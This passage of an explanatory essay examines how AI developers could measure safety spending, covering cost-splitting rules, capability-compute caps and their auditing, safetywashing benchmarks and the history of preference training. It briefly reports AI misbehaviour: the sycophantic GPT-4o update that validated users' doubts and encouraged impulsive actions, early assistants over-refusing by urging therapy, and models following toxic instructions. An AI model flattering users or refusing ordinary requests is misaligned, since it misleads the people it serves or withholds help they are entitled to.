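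How a donor counts mixed projects matters most when they make up much of the budget. Suppose a donor has $100 million of projects with climate as a principal objective and $400 million with climate as a significant one. If it counts the first group in full, its climate total is $500 million when it also counts all of the second group, $260 million when it counts 40% of it, and $100 million when it counts none. The same projects with the same scores can therefore produce totals that differ by a factor of five.

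De la Fuente and Pizarro make a related criticism of government schemes for tagging environmental items in budgets. Because these schemes developed separately from any comprehensive accounting system, their results aren't comparable across countries or even over time. AI companies' figures could easily have the same problem. If one company counted 25% of its spending on mixed work as safety and another counted 75%, the second could report a much larger safety share while doing less safety work.

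A shared convention would remove most of that difference, and it could show a trend without being exactly right. If every company counted 40% of its spending on mixed work as safety spending every year, a company that doubled its mixed work would double that part of its reported total, whatever the true share was. The trend would mislead only if the nature of the mixed work changed, for instance if projects with the same score became steadily more commercial.

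Splitting the cost therefore works best when someone outside the company sets the weights before the year begins. The company should also publish the amount of work at each score, so that a reader who thinks a weight of 40% is too high can recalculate with 20%. Because the weights are invented, a range would reflect the uncertainty better than an exact figure such as 16.3%.

### Counting only the extra cost

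The extra-cost method replaces the weight with a comparison, counting only how much more a product costs than a similar conventional one. De la Fuente and Pizarro give the electric car as an example of a product that helps the environment although that isn't its main purpose, since people buy cars to get around. Suppose the electric model costs $40,000 and a similar petrol car costs $34,000. Counting the full $40,000 as environmental spending would include much of the cost of ordinary motoring, while counting nothing would ignore the reason for the higher price. The extra-cost method counts the $6,000 difference.

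A UN paper on an integrated framework for environmental accounts proposes valuing cleaner and more efficient products at both full cost and extra cost. Full cost makes it easier to match supply with demand because it is what buyers pay. Extra cost is useful for other analysis, such as finding how much more the cleaner product cost.

For an AI project, the formula is:

extra cost = actual cost − cost of the same job without the safety aim

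The cost of doing the same job without the safety aim is hypothetical, because nobody normally does that job, and the estimate depends on what the imagined version leaves out. Suppose a company spends $50 million on turning a raw model into an assistant, and a version with no attempt to prevent harmful answers would have cost $30 million. The safety portion is then $20 million, or 40% of the project. But few customers would buy an assistant that insults them. If the cheapest version that would sell costs $46 million, the safety portion is only $4 million, or 8%.

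The second baseline is better for measuring what a company does beyond what the market rewards. It suits Trout's concern that companies will neglect catastrophes that mostly harm people other than their customers. The first baseline comes closer to measuring all the work that goes into preventing harm. A company that reports an extra cost therefore has to state which baseline it used and why.

Developers can partly test a baseline by training a small model with and without the safety examples and comparing the chip-hours. They can also ask suppliers to price a data centre with and without certain protections. These estimates are imperfect but better than a manager's guess. A small model's costs may not scale in proportion, and leaving out one set of examples can change how much of another set training requires.

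The baseline also changes over time. When a precaution is new, a company can compare its costs with those of competitors who haven't adopted it. Once everyone has adopted it, the extra cost appears to fall to zero, although people are still doing the work. Keeping the baseline fixed for several years helps, as does publishing figures for both the old and new baselines in the year it changes.

Sometimes the extra cost is negative. If a safer training method also needs less human labour than the one it replaces, a strict calculation subtracts the saving from the company's safety spending, which would make the company look less committed to safety because it found a cheaper method. Counting such projects as zero avoids this penalty but leaves them out of the figures, so listing them separately would be clearer.

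The method does have one advantage over the other rules, which is that it can measure the cost of a delay, such as OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026. If a company pays $5 million a day for chips that it has to leave idle during a ten-day safety pause, the pause adds $50 million to the cost of its project.

Extra cost is therefore a good measure of what a company gives up for safety but a poor measure of how much safety work it does. Suppose two hospital software companies take identical precautions, one because its customers insist and the other voluntarily. Under the commercial baseline, the first would report no extra cost and the second would report the full cost of the precautions. Both reports would be accurate, but a patient who compared them would wrongly conclude that the second company's software was safer.

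### Reporting in parts

A developer can avoid some of these choices by publishing several amounts instead of one total. In 2023, Anthropic divided its research into three categories that would suit this: capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Alignment capabilities meant developing methods to make models more helpful, honest and harmless, while alignment science meant studying whether such methods really work. Much of the disputed work falls under alignment capabilities. If a company published an amount for each category, readers who count that work as safety could add its amount to the one for alignment science, and others could leave it out.

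Environmental accounts already separate current spending from investment, and business spending from that of governments and households, according to a UN technical note. The first distinction would be useful for AI companies too. A company that builds a secure data centre in one year and runs it for the next nine would show a large investment followed by modest running costs. If the accounts gave only one total for each year, the company would seem to have lost interest in security after the first.

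Categories of spending can overlap if nobody adds them together. De la Fuente and Pizarro give an example from national accounting: a special account for education can include teaching that takes place in hospitals, even though another account would treat it as health spending. The UN (2025) draft on widening the environmental accounts also allows topics to overlap, and it gives each topic a definition and a list of the activities it includes. An AI developer could similarly publish a safety account and a security account, and include the protection of model weights in both.

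Such lists need revising as concerns change. The older classification of environmental protection had no category for climate. The UN (2026) says that the Classification of Environmental Purposes, which is to replace it in these accounts, became an international standard in 2024. A company's list of safety activities will probably go out of date sooner than the environmental one did.

Reporting in parts can also mean using several units. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measures of how far AI is taking over AI research and what effects this has. These include the number of researchers, how researchers spend their time, how a company distributes its compute, and how its research spending is split between capital, such as chips, and labour. They think a company could track all of these relatively easily except researchers' time. They argue that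 no single measure is sufficient, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

Compute alone missed most of the safety budget in the imaginary company that spent 6% of its compute and 30% of its staff budget on safety. Headcount, in turn, misses the work done by AI agents as research becomes automated. If agents take over the work of half a safety team and those researchers move to capability projects, headcount falls by half even if the amount of safety research stays the same. A reader who also saw the compute figures could tell that the fall might not be due to neglect.

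A report for another imaginary company might look like this:

| Main aim of the work | Share of research compute | Share of research staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Safety alone | 2% | 10% |
| Both, but mainly safety | 4% | 10% |
| Both equally | 10% | 10% |
| Both, but mainly capability | 20% | 20% |
| Capability alone | 64% | 50% |

Applying the main-purpose rule with Anthropic's tie rule to these rows gives 6% of compute and 20% of staff time. A reader who prefers apportionment can choose weights for the three mixed rows. The table also shows that only 2% of this company's compute goes to work with no aim other than safety, which neither total would show.

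Someone still has to place each project in a row, and there are more boundaries to argue about with five rows than with two categories, but each disagreement affects the safety total less. With weights of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, moving a project to the next row changes the total by a quarter of the project's cost, whereas changing its category under the main-purpose rule changes the total by the full cost.

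Companies may object that so much detail would help their competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing some measures only with auditors or important government decision-makers. They also propose that governments collect figures on compute and capital confidentially and possibly publish industry-wide totals. That protects trade secrets, but the public can't tell from an industry total which company spends the least on safety.

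News coverage can also drop detail that a company reports. Anthropic published only two safety shares, and Bloomberg's account still merged them into one range. A company that reports in parts should therefore choose a headline figure itself and state the rule behind it. According to Business Today, Anthropic concedes that the industry has no standard method, so each company would currently have to invent its own rule. A regulator could instead require every company to report the same categories and apply the same weights to all of them. Companies would still report what they did, but the regulator, which doesn't gain from a higher total, would choose the weights.

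## The case for excluding work that also advances capability

Even if a regulator sets the weights for mixed work, developers still get credit for making their models more powerful, so long as the models also become safer. Supporters of the strict rule object to this. People usually ask for safety spending because they fear that safety is falling behind capability, and a project that advances both may leave the gap as wide as before. For example, a training method might make an agent less likely to break its instructions but also let it work unsupervised for twice as long, and the developer may need new precautions for the longer tasks. The strict rule would exclude the whole cost of that method.

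Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it counted evenly split work as capability. The strict rule also excludes work that is mainly about safety if it has a noticeable capability benefit. In the imaginary company that gave 2% of its research compute to safety alone and another 4% to work that was mainly about safety, the safety share would fall from 6% to about 2%.

### Two proposals for limiting capability work

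On 17 November 2026, two pairs of writers proposed boundaries close to this one. Dean and Larsen, writing for the AI Futures Project, want companies to move compute from capability research to customers and safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

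A company that promises to stay under a cap has to show how it uses its chips. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that each company sort its computing jobs into capability and non-capability work, using both AI and human reviewers. They define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capability, even if the same work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of these.

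Their categories cover all of a company's compute, including chips that nobody is using:

| Category | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | Running models for outside users, with a separate figure for the part that feeds back into training |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitoring for misuse |
| Internal inference | Running models inside the company, for example as coding agents or in evaluations; divided into capability and safety |
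| Non-capabilities R&D | Research with minimal effects on capability |
| Capabilities R&D | All other research |
| Idle | Spare chips, downtime and new equipment not yet in use |

Dean and Larsen's threshold varies between categories. They define capability compute as having "any" positive effect on capability, non-capability research as having "minimal" effects, and the safety part of internal inference as having no "significant" ones. Read literally, the first definition would count almost everything as capability compute, since even a test that finds a dangerous fault may teach engineers something useful. Dean and Larsen accept that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use supposedly non-capability compute to make large capability gains.

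Westover and Sheffield concentrate on the definition itself. They want a standard meaning of "capabilities activities" that a law or voluntary commitment could use to limit compute, and they set three requirements for it:

- Substantially restricting the compute spent on these activities should substantially slow AI progress.
- That should remain true when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label.
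- The definition should be fairly simple to apply, so that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it really helps capability.

The last requirement resembles the accountants' test of reliability. Two auditors might disagree about whether a new dataset will make the next model much better, but they can probably agree that a company is using the dataset to train it.

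Classifying everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield reject that solution because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" is presumably important, because a safety project that improves models in general would be hard to distinguish from capability research.

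They would rather label a harmless project capability work than miss a real capability project. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and a cap of 15 on capability work. If an auditor wrongly counts 10 units of safety research toward the cap, the company has only 5 left for capability research, unless it cuts the safety research. If the auditor instead wrongly exempts 10 units of capability research, the company can do 25 units of it, two-thirds more than the cap allows. The first mistake slows progress more than intended and may reduce safety research, but the second defeats the purpose of the cap.

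Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on compute, but less sense for a full account of safety spending, which has to include salaries. Work that needs little compute can greatly advance capability if one researcher's idea makes every later training run more efficient.

### What remains after capability work

Both proposals aim to limit capability work, so neither directly produces a safety share. If a company leaves a tenth of its chips idle, that tenth isn't capability compute, but nobody has used it to make anything safer. The same is true of chips used to write marketing copy for customers. A company could meet a cap on capability research by selling more of its existing service, without hiring any safety researchers.

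After excluding capability work, a developer still has to ask whether the remaining work reduces risk. Dean and Larsen's non-capabilities R&D category comes closest to safety work, but it could also include a study of how customers like their answers laid out. They put safeguard classifiers, which do reduce risk, in a separate category, so anyone who quotes the non-capabilities R&D figure as the safety share would leave those classifiers out.

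Westover and Sheffield suggest removing the exemptions for narrow safety activities, narrow product development or both if their definition proves too difficult to apply. Removing the safety exemption would class all of a company's safety research as capabilities activities. That might still slow AI development, but it would make no sense as a way to measure safety spending.

Their preference for overcounting capability also produces a minimum figure when the aim is to measure safety. A company that reports 2% under a strict definition can fairly claim that it does at least that much safety work. A reader can't conclude that the other 98% does nothing for safety, or that the company does less safety work than a competitor that reports 5% under a looser definition.

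### The incentive to relabel

OpenAI broadened its description of its 20% pledge within thirteen months, although no legal penalty depended on the label. A binding cap on capability spending would create much more pressure to broaden what counts as safety, because each project that a company moved out of the capability category would free room for another. Managers would also learn which descriptions got projects approved. A proposal to "improve long-term planning" might become one to "study reliable behaviour over long tasks", with the same code, data and staff.

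A minimum safety share would create the same temptation, because the company would gain by labeling capability work as safety work. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capability compute among the attacks that worry them most, along with doing capability work on outside compute that the accounts miss. They think both could happen without explicit deception. A researcher may sincerely believe in the safety benefits of a project that the company funds mostly for its other results.

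Their first defence is a detailed log. For each research job, the company would record the owner, the code and datasets used, the chip-hours used, the agent that started it, and any other jobs and agents it started. For customer traffic, the company would record whether the data later goes into training. An auditor could then follow a supposed safety experiment to its results and check whether it produced training data for the company's next model.

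The company would publish its totals regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects labelled as non-capability, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. Sampling only these projects focuses attention on mislabelled capability work, the error that matters most for a cap.

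The chance of catching such work depends on how much of it there is. If a fraction *f* of the company's non-capability compute goes to mislabelled projects, and each of the 30 draws is independent, then:

chance that at least one appears = 1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

The chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project in a report is 96% when the mislabelled share, *f*, is 10%, 79% when it is 5%, and 26% when it is 1%. A company that kept mislabelling 1% would almost certainly have at least one such project drawn within a year of fortnightly reports. But the reader may not recognise it if the company writes the description and says only "reliable behaviour over long tasks".

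Publishing descriptions may also reveal too much. Tan (2026) guesses that AI companies have an "internal warehouse" of alignment science that they can never publish because it is too close to their capability secrets, such as their post-training methods. If he is right, companies will resist random publication even when their safety research is genuine. The strict rule partly answers this objection, because research that a company can't describe without helping rivals build stronger models probably has more than a minimal effect on capability. But this doesn't cover a study of how to get past a model's safeguards, which might help criminals without helping any rival build a better model. The company would have good reason to show such a study only to an auditor.

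Dean and Larsen want a third-party auditor to verify the figures, and they want companies to publish them somewhere that misreporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires, and move to financial disclosures or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to order more internal checks if they could be punished for a false statement. But they concede that executives might lie anyway, or that staff might hide work from them.

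They also argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, it would be larger than the 4% that non-capabilities research receives in their example. An audit might then be accurate enough to show that a company had halved its capability research, but not whether it had doubled its safety research.

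One response is to choose a boundary that is easier to observe. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, while telling safety research from capability research is harder. The simplest option in an earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. A government might enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference, meaning running models they already have. Nobody would need to classify research projects, but safety researchers who need to train models would have to stop too.

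Other proposals still depend on classifying work. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, such as serving customers and developing new applications. The list of risky research might be shorter than a list of everything that improves capability, but companies would have the same reason to redescribe the work on it.

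Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting the models themselves. According to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, he wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a small piece of text or other data), and lower is better. A company couldn't get around such a limit by renaming a project, though it might try to make its model more useful without lowering its perplexity. The limit also wouldn't measure how much the company spent on safety.

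### Measuring the capability gain

Researchers track safety with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, examined whether these benchmarks measure anything different from general capability. "Safetywashing" means presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

The calculation has four steps.

1. Collect the scores of many models on benchmarks of general capability, such as tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns.
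2. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would dominate the result.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the columns that captures the most variation between models. If *z* is a model's rescaled score on a benchmark and *w* is that benchmark's weight, the model's capability score is *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ for *k* benchmarks.
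4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the last step uses Spearman's formula:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The rank correlation is 1 when the two orders are identical, 0 when there is no tendency either way, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 0.8. If the models rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on another safety test, the sum is 26 and the correlation is −0.3. Building stronger models might be enough to make progress on the first test, but progress on the second would need something else.

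Across dozens of models, many safety benchmarks turned out to be closely correlated with both general capability and the compute used in training. The results varied widely between tests, even between tests of related subjects:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Relationship with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | The quality of a chatbot's answers in conversation | Strongly positive |
| ETHICS | Whether a model recognises common moral judgments | Strongly positive |
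| TruthfulQA | Whether a model avoids popular misconceptions | Strongly positive |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to ambiguous questions | Weak or negative |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text-based games | Weak or negative |
| WMDP | Knowledge useful for making weapons, with less knowledge scored as safer | Strongly negative |

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises the approved answer to a moral question, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves in a game. A model can recognise the approved answer and still cheat, and stronger models score better on ETHICS without necessarily behaving better. WMDP, by contrast, measures dangerous knowledge, which tends to increase as models learn more unless someone intervenes.

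*Safetywashing* therefore proposes defining AI safety, in machine learning research, as a set of clearly stated goals that are empirically separable from general capability gains. This gives supporters of the strict rule a better basis for classifying work than a manager's description. Ren and several colleagues later developed MASK, the test in xAI's safety policy that separates lying from ignorance.

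The correlations don't show which projects to exclude, though, because they describe differences between whole models, not the effect of one project. A team might improve a model's TruthfulQA score by training it to admit ignorance, without increasing its general capability. Another team might try to improve scores on BBQ, which has little relationship with capability, and discover a training method that makes the model more capable overall. Excluding projects by benchmark would wrongly exclude the first project and keep the second.

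Company budgets can also produce a correlation between capability and safety scores. If the richest developers build the strongest models and also pay for the most safety training, both scores will rise together even if neither kind of work contributes to the other. The correlation may then change when a cheap but capable model appears without the same safeguards.

Researchers could test this more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the safety method and one without, and comparing their capability scores. They would need to repeat the comparison to separate a real gain from random variation, and someone would still have to decide how large a gain still counts as minimal. Such tests cost money and miss gains that appear later, for example when engineers use a safety team's discovery in the next generation of models. A company could revise its past figures when those gains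 appear, but a regulator couldn't use the revision to enforce last year's limit.

Another objection is that safety gained through greater capability is still safety. If stronger models make fewer dangerous medical errors, patients benefit, whatever caused the improvement. That is a reason to measure those errors, but it doesn't justify counting the whole cost of a stronger model as safety spending. If ordinary capability research will bring the improvement anyway, a safety budget can do more good by paying for something else.

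### What spillovers do to a fixed safety share

Gan's economic model shows why a regulator might care about capability spillovers even if every project described as safety research reduces risk. In the model, capability research advances the frontier, and safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger at every later stage. Moving compute from capability research to safety slows the frontier and gives safety knowledge more time to build up. If the extra compute comes from customers instead, the dates of new capabilities don't change.

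The last claim depends on safety research having no capability spillover. The pace of progress at a given level of capability and installed compute is proportional to:

(capability research's share of compute)^½

The exponent is Gan's baseline assumption, under which halving the research share reduces the pace to about 71% of what it was. As a simple illustration, which is separate from Gan's own spillover calculations, suppose each unit of safety compute also does as much for capability as 0.4 units of capability research. Replace the research share in the formula with the research share plus 0.4 times the safety share. Now raise safety from 5% to 15% of compute, starting from Gan's split of 50% for capability research and 45% for customers:

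| Source of the extra 10 points | Pace without spillover | Pace with spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Unchanged | 3.8% faster |
| Capability research | 10.6% slower | 5.9% slower |

So a regulator who took the compute from customers would speed up AI development while expecting no change in its pace. Taking it from capability research would slow development, but by only a little over half as much as the regulator expected. The safety share is 15% in all four cases.

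Gan also asks what happens if a regulator must commit to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. He compares each fixed rule with the best choice a fully informed regulator could make, and picks the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Among the rules tested, that shortfall is small unless safety work also advances capability. These spillovers matter more than the other unknowns because they change what a rule costs, and so which allocations the regulator can afford.

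That effect doesn't always count against dual-purpose work. Gan's regulator limits both the services that customers lose and the delay before each new capability arrives. If safety research also improves the models, customers get better ones sooner, which makes up for some of what they lost. The regulator might then be able to set a larger safety share. The danger is that safety knowledge has less time to accumulate before stronger models arrive.

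In Gan's model, safety research can considerably reduce the risk of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. If full-speed development has a 75% probability of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and using it early for safety research reduces the probability to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built on judgments about risk, not as estimates of the real danger. They also assume that moving compute from customers to safety research does not change when new capabilities arrive. The strict rule would help a real policy meet that assumption because it counts only work with little spillover into capability.

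### Would the rule discourage useful methods?

The main objection to the strict rule is that it excludes methods that also improve the product, which are the ones supporters of the inclusive rule expect developers to adopt. If regulators reward only methods that don't improve the product, companies might fill their safety departments with research that never benefits customers.

TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a dispute between people who accuse AI companies of pretending to do alignment while working on capabilities and people who think good alignment research can't avoid capability gains. TW123 suspects that the real question is often whether someone is "a good person for doing this research". Separating praise from accounting makes the dispute somewhat less heated, because a company can exclude a project from its safety share and still be right to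 pay for it.

A company can still use a method that is excluded from its published safety share. Customers already give it a reason to, and the same money may do more good in work that customers won't pay for. This argument is strong when the safety share is only informational, but weaker under a cap, where the excluded project has to compete with capability research for limited compute.

Under a cap, though, a company is more likely to cut methods that add a little capability than the most marketable ones. Imagine three projects that need the same amount of compute and reduce risk equally. One adds a lot of capability, one adds slightly more than the minimal amount, and one adds none. The company can run the third outside the cap, and it has good commercial reasons to give the first some of its limited capability compute. The second would use as much of that compute as the first but have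 much less commercial value, so the company is likely to cut it.

That is a drawback, because a small capability gain doesn't make a safety method less worthwhile. A regulator could reduce the problem by setting the minimal threshold a little higher, or by counting only part of such a project's compute toward the cap. Counting only part would require estimating each project's capability benefit. Westover and Sheffield hoped to avoid this because experts find it so hard to agree on those estimates. A higher threshold would be simpler, but companies could run many projects just below it, and their small gains could add up to a large one.

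## Preference training: does commercial value disqualify it?

A single preference-training run can teach a chatbot to write better cover letters and to refuse to help plan a bank robbery. The procedure is the same for both, so whether the run's cost counts as safety spending depends on what the developer used it to teach, not on the method.

### From comparisons to an assistant

Preference training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text but not to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explained how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. The work took three steps:

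1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer a higher score the more the contractors would probably like it.
3. The assistant answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored its answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely.

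The reward model learns from pairs of answers. For each pair, its error, or loss, is:

loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(rejected answer))

Here *r* is the score, and σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) turns a difference in scores into a predicted probability that a person would choose the preferred answer. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training minimizes the average loss.

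The third step then adjusts the assistant to maximise the average value of:

*r*(answer) − β × log(probability under the new model ÷ probability under the starting model)

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the one produced in the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without a penalty, training may lead the model to odd answers that score well but that people would dislike.

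Neither formula contains anything about safety, so a safety aim has to come from the examples or the judgments. Developers have three main ways to add one. They can include demonstrations in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request, ask people to compare answers by how harmful they are, or write down principles and have a model judge answers against them. Anthropic used the third method in *Constitutional AI* (2022) to replace human judgments of harmlessness, though people still judged helpfulness.

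InstructGPT made little use of any of these. OpenAI's alignment team built it but trained it to put helpfulness first when a user asked for something harmful, leaving refusals for later work. For the final tests, the team asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because "this is what we really care about". Under the main-purpose rule, the project could therefore count as safety work because of the team that ran it, or as product work because of what the training rewarded.

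### What the first experiments found

InstructGPT was a better product than the original GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, contractors chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

The safety results were more mixed. On tasks such as summaries, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT's answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic language, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, so following instructions better also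 makes a model more dangerous with a malicious user.

All this took little computing power. Ouyang and colleagues measured it in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second:

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 4.9 | 0.13% |
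| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

These amounts are so small that counting all of InstructGPT's training as safety, or none of it, would have made little difference to OpenAI's safety share measured in compute. It could have made more difference to a share measured in money or staff time, because the table leaves out the work of about 40 contractors and the researchers who supervised them.

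Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published a month later, is more useful for sorting costs because it used separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, workers asked the model for help with a task and chose the better of two answers. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the worse answer. There were about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 for harmlessness, or 27% of the total.

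They then trained reward models on eleven mixtures of the data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so only the proportions changed. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense, because the most helpful answer to a burglar's question is usually also the most harmful. Assistants trained only on helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained on both.

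Too much weight on harmlessness led some early assistants to tell users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think this happened because a flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on harmlessness, while being helpful takes more skill. They partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness prompts. A developer that added harmlessness data just to raise its reported safety share might bring the problem back.

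### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is the performance that a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team reduced this loss by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step of training, although InstructGPT still lagged on some of the tests. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high alignment tax would encourage people to use unaligned models that were better at these tasks.

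Early evidence from Anthropic suggested that large models might avoid the alignment tax. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest measures, such as a well-chosen prompt, didn't make large models perform worse. When Bai and colleagues applied full preference training to models of seven sizes, the smaller ones did worse on a wide range of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and did as well as before on tests with them. Preference training also made larger models better at writing Python, although the comparisons used for training contained almost no code. The gain was modest, and a suitable prompt produced a slightly larger one.

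These results are awkward for the strict rule. A company using these tests could count the cost of the training for a small model, which scored worse afterward, but would have to exclude it for a large model, which scored better. The large model is likely to have more users, so the rule would exclude the training where it probably protects the most people.

### Did RLHF research mainly make chatbots saleable?

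Safety researchers have argued for years about whether developing RLHF was a good idea. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended his work on it at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had always expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't reliably judge the consequences of an AI system's actions and because a system might behave well until it could do serious damage. But he thought researchers would struggle to make progress on those problems until they had a basic method working. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other before a human judge, also rely on learning from expensive human judgments.

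Christiano argued that developing RLHF had sped up AI progress only slightly. He wrote that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone else would develop it. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

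His critics thought ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier, proved him wrong. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one of them argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because they said controversial things, and RLHF gave developers a way to stop that. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which he thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. He attributed this to a lack of RLHF, but the claim that Sydney was trained without it was another commenter's guess.

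Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought it would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead. The two sides disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggested. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano said he was probably happy to accept. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra money would do three to five times as much to speed up AI as other investment, because more of it would go directly towards building general AI.

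It's hard to say who was right about the cause, because nobody released a version of ChatGPT without RLHF that was otherwise identical. Commenters compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, but their other training data may have differed too.

Another commenter's objection matters more for accounting. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, its safety benefits would have come anyway too, so Christiano's argument seems to cancel out both the harm and the good. Christiano replied that doing something sooner still matters. That's a reasonable defence of research in 2017, when the method was new, but it gives little support to a company that counts routine preference training as safety spending today, when every competitor does it too.

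Christiano warned against a vague association between "RLHF progress" and "alignment progress", and said that research should come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. A project to stop models from hiding what they know would meet that standard, but collecting more comparisons to improve cover letters wouldn't, even if the same team did both with the same software.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

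*Compendium of problems with RLHF* includes the objection that the method rewards whatever people find convincing or pleasant, whether or not it's true. An OpenAI update in April 2025 showed how this can happen in a product. It made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company recognised that this raised safety concerns, including risks to mental health. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

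One cause was probably a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the update generally did well on the company's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and started withdrawing it three days later.

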